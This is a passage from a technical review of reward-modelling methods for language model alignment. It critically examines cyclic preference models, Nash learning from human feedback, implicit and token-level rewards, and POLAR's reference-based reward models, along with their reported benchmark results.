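Much of the gain disappeared when Huang, Li and colleagues retrained both models for *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026). Their Bradley-Terry baseline on Gemma scored 79.8, five points higher than before, and the best vector model scored 81.0. One likely reason is that they divided the scores by a temperature of 0.1 in every model's loss, while Zhang and colleagues list that setting only for their own. On RewardBench 2, the vector models scored 55.3 and 56.4 with Gemma, against 55.9 for Bradley-Terry.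 With Llama, they scored 70.1 and 69.7, against 70.1.

### A game in place of a reward

Without a score for each answer, a policy has no reward to maximise. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward with a game between two policies, each trying to produce answers that beat the other's. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

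$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\big]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $y_1$ comes from $\pi_1$ and $y_2$ from $\pi_2$. The first policy tries to raise $J$ and the second tries to lower it. At the Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Because the game is symmetric, both players end up with the same policy, and against any other policy its value of $J$ is at least one half.

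In the 70% cycle, a policy that always answers A loses 70% of the time to one that always answers C. Without the KL penalty, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time and wins exactly half the time against any policy.

The Nash policy can differ from the reward-maximising one even without a cycle. In the earlier Borda count example, Bradley-Terry training put B first even though 60% of annotators preferred A. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy always answers A, which beats each rival by 60 to 40, and adding more weak answers like C wouldn't change that. However, 40% of annotators rank A last. The Nash objective depends only on how an answer does against the strongest opponent, not on how it does on average against a broad set of alternatives. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call this objective more pessimistic than maximising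 a reward and question whether it suits the training of generative models.

Most methods search for the equilibrium in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates several answers per prompt, the preference model estimates how often each one beats the policy's other answers, and training raises the probability of the answers that win often. After $T$ rounds, the average of all the policies is within roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$ of equilibrium, up to a constant factor. Wu and colleagues extend the game to several opponents, such as earlier versions of the policy, and keep the same rate as long as all players share one preference model.

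This guarantee is of limited use in practice. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each ran three rounds and evaluated the individual policies instead of their average. Zhang and colleagues also used the average preference score $s$ in place of the win probability. In their tests with 2-billion-parameter preference models, GPT-4-turbo preferred the third-round policy's answers to a reference model's 48.3% of the time when the policy was trained with the vector model and 44.2% with Bradley-Terry. But the vector-trained policy wrote longer answers, and it was behind after a correction for length, 37.7% to 42.2%. The correction also reversed the order with 8-billion-parameter preference models.

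### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang and colleagues build on a theorem from game theory that any table of pairwise scores splits in exactly one way into two parts. One is a ranking part, made of differences between single scores, and the other is a remainder that averages to zero for every answer. An answer's single score is its average pairwise score against all answers, including a score of zero against itself.

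Suppose the log-odds of preference are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for A over C. The average scores are 2/3 for A and −1/3 each for B and C. In the ranking part, A is therefore 1 above both B and C, which tie. The remainder is 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for C over A, a pure cycle. Huang and colleagues call this remainder cyclic, but it need not mean that anyone's preferences run in a circle. If labellers also slightly preferred A to C, the order would be transitive, but there would still be a remainder because the log-odds for A over C would be less than 3, the sum of the other two.

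Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model has one output for each part:

$$s(A\succ B)=r_A-r_B+v_A^{\top}Wv_B,$$

where $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix. They designed it for prompts where one answer beats every member of a cycle. With only two numbers per answer, the General Preference Model cannot represent this, because the vectors of a cycle must surround the origin, whereas an answer beats only the vectors within 180 degrees on one side of it. Huang and colleagues further claim that, for any fixed vector length, some cycle leaves no room for a dominant answer. The proof, however, fixes the vectors of the cycle in advance. With four or more numbers, one can rearrange the vectors in their own example, keep the same pairwise scores and fit in the dominant answer.

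On RewardBench 2, the hybrid model's best scores were 57.6 with Gemma and 71.0 with Llama, which are 1.7 and 0.9 points above Bradley-Terry. Sampling error on these averages is around 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues cite the ties domain as evidence that the model handles complex preferences better, but the Llama version's lead over Bradley-Terry there is one question out of 102 (74.51% against 73.53%).

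The two parts are also not fully separated. Full separation requires the vectors $v$, which each have length 1, to average to zero, but in a trained Gemma model their average was about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vector part may therefore encode some of the ranking.

They also propose a training method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization. In round $t$, the new policy is the one that minimises

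$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\bigg[\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\big(\hat P_t(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2\bigg],$$

so an answer that wins more than half of its comparisons becomes more likely. The estimate $\hat P_t$ changes from round to round. It comes from the score $(1+1/\sqrt t)$ times the ranking part plus $(1-1/\sqrt t)$ times the cyclic part. Huang and colleagues prove that the average policy still approaches the equilibrium of the full preference game at the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate. The results after three rounds, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, were as follows. The first two benchmarks report win rates in per cent (corrected for length on AlpacaEval), and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10. In each cell, the first figure is for the Gemma preference model and the second for the Llama one.

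| Preference model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33.1 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1 / 40.6 | 40.9 / 43.7 | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| General Preference Model | 40.3 / 41.1 | 42.1 / 41.2 | 7.70 / 7.55 |
| Hybrid, fixed weights | 43.0 / 40.6 | 43.6 / 44.6 | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.8 / 41.9 | 46.8 / 44.7 | 8.24 / 7.86 |

The hybrid model with changing weights did best on the first two benchmarks, clearly with Gemma and narrowly with Llama. Over the three rounds, the cyclic part had weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42, while the ranking part had 2, 1.71 and 1.58, so the best policies came from a preference signal that was mostly an ordinary ranking. When Huang and colleagues reversed the schedule to start with the cyclic part, the AlpacaEval result with Llama fell from 41.9 to 38.7. They did not apply the same scaling to a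 plain Bradley-Terry model, so some of the gain may come from larger scores in the early rounds.

### Richer representations expose more disagreement

A reward model can give two answers different scores only if its internal representation distinguishes them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this to split a reward model's excess loss (the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the true preference probabilities) into two parts. The embedding loss comes from merging answers that people treat differently. The agreement cost comes from preferences among the remaining answers that no single score can express. A richer representation reduces the embedding loss but separates more answers, so a single score has more comparisons to fit and the agreement cost tends to rise.

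In the example, three answers with the features (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) form a cycle in which each preference is two to one. A representation that keeps only the first feature merges (1,0) with (1,1). One of these beats (0,1) two-thirds of the time and the other loses to it two-thirds of the time, so the merged answer beats (0,1) half the time. A single score fits that perfectly, and the whole excess loss of 0.057 per comparison is embedding loss. If the representation keeps both features, the best score still has an excess loss of 0.057, but all of it is agreement cost.

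Dong and colleagues conclude that the smallest and largest representations can both be suboptimal. Their example doesn't quite support this, since the total loss stayed the same. If a richer representation contains everything in a poorer one, it allows all the same reward functions, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. In experiments on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, they often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate size. Limited data or imperfect training seems the most likely explanation.

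### Are the cycles preferences or noise?

Whether developers should give up scalar scores depends mainly on how much of human preference the scores fail to capture. Koriyama and Liang prove that if the log-odds of preference exactly equal differences in score, and the game uses these log-odds in place of win probabilities, the Nash policy is the same as the usual reward-trained policy. If score differences miss only a small part of the log-odds, the two policies differ only slightly.

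The example with log-odds of 2, 1 and 0 shows the size of the effect. Suppose the three answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty has a strength of 1. A policy trained on the ranking part alone produces A, B and C about 58%, 21% and 21% of the time. The Nash policy for the full preferences produces them about 52%, 18% and 31% of the time. A remains the most common answer even though the cycle in this example is as strong as the ranking.

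Counting cycles in preference data can easily exaggerate how common cyclic preferences are, because single votes can form cycles by chance. If three answers are equally good and labellers choose at random, with one vote per pair, a quarter of the sets of three votes form a cycle. Even if labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the answers' scores are 2, 1 and 0, 13% of the sets do. A pairwise model that favours whichever answer comes first would also produce a cycle if it compared A with B, B with C, and C with A in that order.

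Repeated votes on the same pairs would help to distinguish these cases. No ranking can agree with more than two of the preferences A over B, B over C, and C over A. In any mix of annotators with consistent scores, the three preference rates can therefore add up to at most 2, apart from sampling error. The rates in the cycle at the start of this section add up to 2.1, so pooling consistent annotators could not have produced them. Some annotators would have to have circular preferences themselves, or change their criterion from pair to pair.

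This literature contains little direct evidence of cycles. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's 1969 psychology paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*, but they constructed the cycles in their own tests by switching between criteria. Dong and colleagues come closer to measuring cycles with their agreement cost, which rose on all the real datasets as the representation became more detailed. However, transitive preferences whose strengths don't add up also raise this cost, and so can noise in a limited number of votes. Training data also rarely contains a cycle, because each answer typically appears in only one comparison. A vector model would have to infer cycles from comparisons among similar answers.

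Even a real cycle may do little harm to the policy. Training on equal scores doesn't change how often the policy produces A, B and C relative to one another. If the starting model produces each a third of the time, it is already at the Nash equilibrium. But if it strongly favours one answer, say A, Nash training would move some probability to C, which beats A, while a scalar reward would leave the proportions as they were.

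## Can a reward be computed for each token of an answer?

A standard reward model leaves reinforcement learning to work out which tokens of an answer earned its score. An implicit reward model gives every token a score of its own without extra labels. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the log ratio between the trained model $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ splits into a sum:

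$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. A token contributes $0.69\beta$ if training doubled its probability and $-0.69\beta$ if training halved it. *ARCA* (2026) describes Reinforced Token Optimization, a method that trains a model by DPO and passes these terms to PPO as token rewards.

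The terms have a clear meaning if the trained model is exactly the best policy for some reward under a KL penalty. Each term is then the amount by which its token changes

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid s\big],$$

an average of the final reward over the ways the reference model might continue the partial answer $s$, weighted towards the best outcomes. Take $\beta=1$ and a question that the reference model answers "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, followed by an explanation. If every answer that starts with "Yes" has a reward of 1 and every other answer has 0, $V$ starts at $\log\frac{e+1}{2}=0.62$. "Yes" contributes 0.38, "No" contributes −0.62, and the explanation contributes nothing because the reward no longer depends on it.

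A real model only approximates this. The DPO loss depends on the sum of the terms, so there is no direct label for which token deserved the credit. Dividing a score among tokens doesn't change the total, so the same answers remain best if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Token rewards may therefore make policy training faster or steadier, but they can't correct a wrong total.

### Implicit rewards depend on wording

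The totals tend to be less accurate than a scalar model's scores, but on RewardBench the two types of model also differed in starting model and data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed those differences in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by training a scalar and an implicit reward model from the same language model, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so only the formula for the score differed.

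Razin and colleagues first prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. This contradicts a popular explanation, which holds that the model must learn to write good answers, often a harder task than recognising them, because raising an implicit reward means raising an answer's probability. An implicit model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=\beta$ that factor is about 2.7, so a model that started with one chance in a billion would end with less than three in a billion.

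They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to verify but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit model correctly distinguished valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for the scalar model. But the implicit model did not produce any valid routes, even for the networks in its training data.

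The explanation they support is that implicit models learn too much about particular tokens. Suppose training changes only the output layer. One step on a preference pair then changes a scalar model's score for a new answer $\bar y$ in proportion to

$$\big\langle h(\bar y),\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of an answer. An answer gains if its hidden state is closer to the winner's than to the loser's, whatever words it uses. For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a training answer. The coefficient on the winner's tokens is positive where the two tokens are identical but can be negative where they differ. This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. If training makes "agree" more likely in some context, "concur" may become less likely there, although it means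 the same thing.

In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained scalar and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of these answers, the scalar models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%. That is far below chance, so training had pushed the paraphrases' rewards in the wrong direction.

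On ordinary preference data the effect is smaller and does not always favour the scalar model. These are average accuracies in per cent for six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds each:

| Training data | Test | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
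| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models trained on chat were ten points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this, and sensitivity to wording does not obviously account for it. They did rule out two other possible causes of the implicit models' weakness elsewhere, namely subtracting the reference model's log probability and using hidden states from the middle of an answer.

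In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) compared implicit and scalar reward models at larger sizes, training them on 90% of an 80,000-pair Skywork dataset. On held-out pairs, the implicit models' accuracy levelled off at about 83% from 4 billion parameters, while the scalar models' accuracy rose from 90.3% at 4 billion to 93.5% at 32 billion. On RewardBench 2, the implicit model was well ahead at 1.7 billion parameters (42.1 to 28.7) but far behind at 32 billion (52.0 to 73.4). The implicit models' advantage in unfamiliar domains may therefore be limited to small models. This comparison is less controlled than Razin and colleagues' because Nikulkov used different software and a different learning rate for the implicit models.

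Razin and colleagues tested only the total rewards of whole answers, but the same competition between words for probability should affect token rewards. A good synonym can receive a negative reward only because training raised the probability of another word in its place.

### Does a pretrained model already contain a reward?

Implicit reward models still need preference data, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that an ordinary language model already contains a reward in its logits (the raw numbers that it converts into next-token probabilities). The argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward someone was pursuing from their behaviour. Here the behaviour is human writing, and each token is a choice.

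Suppose an expert writer in context $s$ picks token $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the writer can expect after choosing $a$, including a bonus for keeping choices varied, and $\alpha$ sets how random the choices are. A language model trained to imitate this writer produces the same probabilities from its logits, so one can read the logits as estimates of $Q$. To find what the token itself earned, the inverse soft Bellman operator subtracts the value of the context $s'$ that follows it:

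$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s'), \qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}.$$

Because $Q(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)$, each token's reward is also $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s')$. When we add up the rewards of a whole answer, every intermediate value cancels. If the value after the last token is zero, the total is

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x).$$

$V(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the recovered reward ranks answers by their probability under the language model. If we use this reward to train the same model with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$. This shifts probability toward the answers that were already more likely. With $\alpha=\beta$, for example, two answers that started at 60% and 40% end at 69% and 31%.

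The individual token rewards are less certain than the total. Adding 5 to every logit in one context changes no probability, but it raises the reward of the next token by 5 and lowers that of the previous token by 5. Pretraining doesn't favor either version, because it depends only on the probabilities. The Bradley-Terry loss also leaves an arbitrary constant in the reward, but only one per prompt rather than one per token.

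The inference from logits to reward also assumes that the training text came from near-optimal writers. This is implausible for internet text, whose writers had many different aims and often made mistakes. If most pages on a subject repeat a misconception, the recovered reward is higher for the misconception. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this mimetic bias, because the signal measures statistical likelihood and not whether a deduction is sound. Its method samples several solutions, keeps those whose final result passes a check, and rewards the policy for staying close to what these have in common. The paper reports 8.5 to 14.2% better reasoning accuracy than with standard rewards of this kind. However, the check adds information about correctness that the logits did not contain.

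The assumption becomes more plausible if developers first fine-tune the model on carefully chosen text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) starts from such a specialist model and finds that its log probability is still a poor reward for open-ended writing, because it favours trivial text. This problem would remain even if the training text came from near-optimal writers. Each additional token can only lower an answer's probability, and a predictable phrase lowers it least, so the most probable answer tends to be short and bland even if the training text was neither. The paper corrects for this by comparing the specialist with a general-purpose model, which restores the two-model comparison that the implicit reward relies on.

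### Token scores from a separate network

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, return to preference pairs but train the token scores in a network that does not generate text. They were dissatisfied with DPO's token rewards. In one arithmetic example, a DPO model gave large rewards to line breaks and overlooked the amounts of money on which the answer depended. Their alternative, the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM), gives token $y_t$ in context $s_t$ a score $Z(s_t,y_t)$ and minimises

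$$-\log\sigma\bigg(\beta\Big[\frac1N\sum_{t}Z(s_t^w,y_t^w)-\frac1M\sum_{t}Z(s_t^l,y_t^l)\Big]-\gamma\bigg),$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The experiments used $\beta=0.2$ and $\gamma=2$. This is a Bradley-Terry loss with a margin, applied to the average token score. The network can learn where credit belongs by pooling many pairs. If a certain wrong step appears mostly in rejected answers, its tokens end up with low scores.

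Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a theory in which the scores define a probability distribution over all possible next tokens, which they call a discriminative policy. The exact formula needs a sum over the whole vocabulary at every step. They drop these sums by assuming that the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on one token at each step, and treat what remains as the constant $\gamma$. They conclude that $Z$ can replace the optimal $Q$ when PPO computes how much better a token was than the alternatives.

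They did measure low entropy in networks that started from fine-tuned language models. But near-certainty about the next token is more plausible in arithmetic than in an essay, where many next words would work equally well. Without the sums, the loss also involves only tokens that appear in the two answers, so the scores of all other tokens can take any value. The final loss therefore doesn't ensure that $Z$ behaves like a $Q$-function.

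In the main experiments, the policy had 3 billion parameters and every reward model started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For mathematics, each preference pair contained a correct solution and an incorrect one. The table gives the average share of problems solved at the first attempt on two test sets, GSM8K and MATH. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, changes each token's log probability in proportion to that token's reward.

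| Reward model | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| DPO log ratios | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of transformed token logits | 48.5 | 47.1 |
| Q-RM | 52.6 | 53.3 |

The reward models were the same size and trained on the same data, so the comparisons are informative, but the PPO column probably understates how well the single score works. Chen and colleagues set PPO's discount factor to 0.9, which shrinks a reward by 10% for every token between it and the token being credited. If this applied to the single score, only about 0.5% of it would reach a token 50 places before the end. Q-RM avoids the problem because its scores go directly into the calculation of each token's advantage. The same doubt applies to the claim that Q-RM needed only a twelfth as many samples to match the single score on GSM8K.

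REINFORCE gives a better indication, with Q-RM leading by 4.7 points. Q-RM's lead was still a substantial 3 points over the best result with a single score, which was 50.3 from RLOO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Q-RM also led when the policy and the reward model both had 8 billion parameters, so its success does not depend on a much larger reward model.

The advantage is less clear for general instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, REINFORCE won 29.3% of comparisons when it used Q-RM and 26.4% when it used a single score, with standard errors of about 1.4 points. Correcting for length reduced the gap to half a point. Under PPO, the averaged logits won 28.9% and Q-RM won 27.2%. Q-RM was less accurate on pairs of GSM8K solutions than both the single-score model and the DPO model, even though it trained the better policy.

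### Dividing a score that already exists

Other methods keep an existing reward model and divide its reward among the tokens. One does so in proportion to the model's attention weights, which measure how much the last token's representation draws on each earlier token. In Chen and colleagues' PPO test, this method scored 46.7, the same as the undivided reward. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), RED fits a linear regression to the reward model's hidden states to estimate each token's contribution. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) takes a reward for each sentence and splits it among that sentence's tokens. A small network learns the split as the policy trains, while the reward model stays fixed.

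Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in reward when a meaningless token replaces it. Measuring this directly would take 500 extra runs of the reward model for a 500-token answer. They estimate it instead as

$$\big(e_t-e_{\text{null}}\big)\cdot\nabla_{e_t}r,$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding and $e_{\text{null}}$ that of the meaningless token. The gradient gives the estimates for all tokens in one forward and one backward pass. It is a linear approximation, and swapping one token for another may be too large a change for it to be accurate.

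Wu and colleagues report scores 11.5 points higher than with an outcome reward on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 4.9 points higher on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images. They apply the method to a process reward model, which judges the intermediate steps of a solution, so some of the improvement may come from judging steps rather than from computing a reward for each token.

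### Predicting the final score at every token

A scalar reward model also produces a number at every token before the last, but the Bradley-Terry loss never uses these numbers. When Nikulkov compared them halfway through two answers, ordinary reward models picked the better answer only 48 to 60% of the time. Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), trains each output to equal the final score that one would expect from that point:

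$$r(x,y_{\le k})=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{\le k}\big].$$

The network needs no new parts, because its output at each token already depends only on the text up to there. Write $r_k$ for the output after token $k$ and $K$ for the last token. TCRM adds two losses to the Bradley-Terry loss, for both the chosen and the rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lookahead}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k-\text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1}-\text{sg}[r_k]\big)^2.$$

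In the main experiments, their weights were 0.01 and 0.1. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the bracketed number as a fixed target, so these losses move only the earlier output, towards the later one.

Minimizing squared error makes the model predict an expected value. If half of the answers that begin the same way finish with a score of 2 and half with 0, predicting 1 gives the smallest average squared error. The lookahead loss fits this prediction directly. The smoothness loss reaches it in stages, because it trains each output to match the average of the next one, which is trained the same way on the one after that.

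Both losses have counterparts in reinforcement learning. PPO normally trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come, and uses this prediction to check whether an answer turned out better than expected. Monte Carlo learning fits the prediction to the reward that followed, and temporal-difference learning fits it to the prediction one step later. In RLHF the only reward comes at the end, so the lookahead loss has the Monte Carlo form and the smoothness loss has the temporal-difference form. The target is the reward model's own final score, which may be wrong.

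A token's credit is the change it makes in the model's output, $r_k-r_{k-1}$. In the earlier yes-or-no example, a perfect TCRM model would start at 0.5 and give "Yes" a credit of 0.5 and "No" a credit of −0.5. Nikulkov also scored a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The output dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as the later numbers were right.

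These are the results on held-out Skywork pairs. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent at the end of the answers, then halfway through:

| Base model | Scalar | Implicit | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.5 / 84.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 / 60.1 | 83.4 / 79.7 | 93.6 / 88.7 |
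| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 93.6 / 88.9 |

At 32 billion parameters, accuracy halfway through the answer rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy at the end hardly changed. The abstract reports an improvement "from 50% to 88.9%", which combines the initial accuracy of smaller models with the improved accuracy of the largest. In the Qwen series, the implicit model was more accurate halfway through at 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but it was always less accurate at the end.

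How accurately TCRM can judge a half-finished answer depends on the dataset. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy halfway through was 84.6% on Skywork pairs but only 66.1% on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, where it was 72.5% at the end. The two answers in a Skywork pair may often differ in style within the first few lines. That would make early prediction easy, so high accuracy halfway through would not show that the model can locate mistakes.

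Nikulkov found that the outputs are only approximately expected values. When an intermediate output was high, the final score tended to be higher still, so the outputs did not use all the information in the text. The case for stop-gradient is also doubtful. Nikulkov writes that accuracy at the end falls faster without it, but the printed results show the opposite. With a lookahead weight of 1, accuracy was 72.8% with stop-gradient and 83.8% without.

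ProcessBench tests more directly whether a model can locate mistakes. The model must identify the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or confirm that there is none, and its accuracies on flawed and correct solutions are combined into an F1 score. An 8-billion-parameter TCRM model averaged 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best implicit model of the same size. Both were trained on the same solutions, with labels only for the final answer. The lead is small and comes from a single training run, and the implicit model scored higher on the easiest of the four problem sets.

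The best model trained on labels for individual steps has 72 billion parameters and scored 78.3. Size explains little of the gap, since a 7-billion-parameter model from the same series scored 73.5. Two older 8-billion-parameter models trained on step labels scored below 30, so such labels do not guarantee a good result. TCRM scored only 23.7 when trained on Skywork preferences instead of mathematics, so a general reward model trained this way may be poor at locating mathematical errors.

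Nikulkov used TCRM in policy training to save computation, not to supply token rewards. The policy still received one score at the end of each answer, but the same network also served as PPO's value model. Using a frozen TCRM model as both reward and value model cut peak memory per processor by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and time per training step by 19%. A separate reward model, not used in training, gave the resulting policy scores comparable to those of ordinary PPO.

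Gemini 3 Pro judged answer quality for a different version, in which a small trainable add-on turned the TCRM model into the value model. It preferred that policy's answers on 33.7% of 1,000 prompts and ordinary PPO's on 34.3%, a difference too small to detect. This version saved the same amount of memory but took 2% longer per step, which Nikulkov attributes to an inefficient implementation. So no single version has both saved time and matched PPO's quality in the judge's comparison. RLOO needs no value model, so it would be a natural baseline for the memory saving, but Nikulkov compared TCRM only with PPO.

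## Should a reward model measure closeness to a reference answer?

A scalar reward model has to store its entire standard for a good answer in its weights. A reference answer can supply part of that standard by showing what the developer wants for a particular prompt. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in Policy Discriminative Learning (POLAR), a method from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University. A POLAR reward model takes a prompt, a reference and a candidate answer, and outputs one number. Training makes this number higher when the candidate looks like the work of the policy that wrote the reference.

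Dou and colleagues object that preference labels tie a reward model to one criterion, although criteria often have opposites. If one developer wants brief answers and another wants thorough ones, no single ranking suits both. A reward model trained only to tell policies apart could serve either developer, because each would choose reference answers of the kind they want.

### From a log ratio to a similarity score

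The argument for POLAR starts from the log-ratio form of the reward under a KL penalty. Averaging that reward over answers from the best policy $\pi^*$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Dou and colleagues leave out the last term and note that the divergence is zero when the two policies are the same. They conclude that a reward model can measure how far the policy in training is from a target policy. One reference answer represents the target policy, and one sampled answer represents the policy in training.

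The equation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In the equation, the average reward is high when the best policy is far from the starting one, whereas POLAR gives high scores to answers that are close to the reference. The contrastive training loss, which compares a matching pair of answers with a mismatched one, doesn't estimate a divergence either. Like the standard Bradley-Terry loss, it leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary. The derivation is best read as motivation for a loss that trains the model to rank answers by similarity.

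For example, suppose there are only two policies. Asked to name a colour, the first answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, and the second does the reverse. Each training example has a reference and a matching answer, both from the same policy, and a mismatched answer from the other policy. When the reference is "red", the matching answer is "red" and the mismatched one "blue" in 52% of examples, while the matching answer is "blue" and the mismatched one "red" in 16%. The loss is therefore lowest when "red" scores $\ln(0.52/0.16)=1.18$ more than "blue". When the reference is "blue", "blue" should score higher by the same amount.

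Suppose we use this reward to train a new policy to match the first one, the target, with references sampled from the target. "Red" scores 1.18 more than "blue" four times out of five and 1.18 less otherwise, an average lead of 0.71. Without a KL penalty, the new policy learns to answer "red" every time, because the similarity score is highest on average for the target's most typical answer. Minimising a true divergence would teach it to answer "blue" a fifth of the time, as the target does.

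### Pre-training and fine-tuning

For pre-training, Dou and colleagues took the opening of a piece of ordinary text, up to 1,024 tokens long, and drew two policies at random from a pool of 184. The pool held 106 public language models and 78 checkpoints from the training of one more. The first policy wrote two continuations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the second wrote one, $b$. With $a_1$ as the reference, the loss is

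$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big).$$

Nobody has to label the texts, because the experimenters know which policy wrote each one. The 7-billion-parameter model started from an existing InternLM2.5 language model and trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, wrote about 99% of those tokens.

A model can get good at this task without learning anything about quality, because quirks in an answer help to identify the policy that wrote it. Some policies in the pool tended to repeat themselves in loops, for example, and Dou and colleagues shortened the loops but kept traces of the repetition. The 1.8-billion-parameter model picked the answer that people preferred in 66.3% of comparisons after pre-training alone, and in 74.0% after fine-tuning.

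The fine-tuning data consist of 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that people ranked from best to worst, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The best answer becomes the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,y_2)-r(x,y_1,y_3)\big).$$

Both losses keep the Bradley-Terry form and change only the inputs, so the difference between two scores is still a log-odds, but now it is the log-odds that one answer matches the reference better than the other. In the paper's theory, all three answers come from one policy, and humans rank them as if they came from different policies. In practice, most prompts came from public preference datasets that already had two answers per prompt, and a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 wrote the third.

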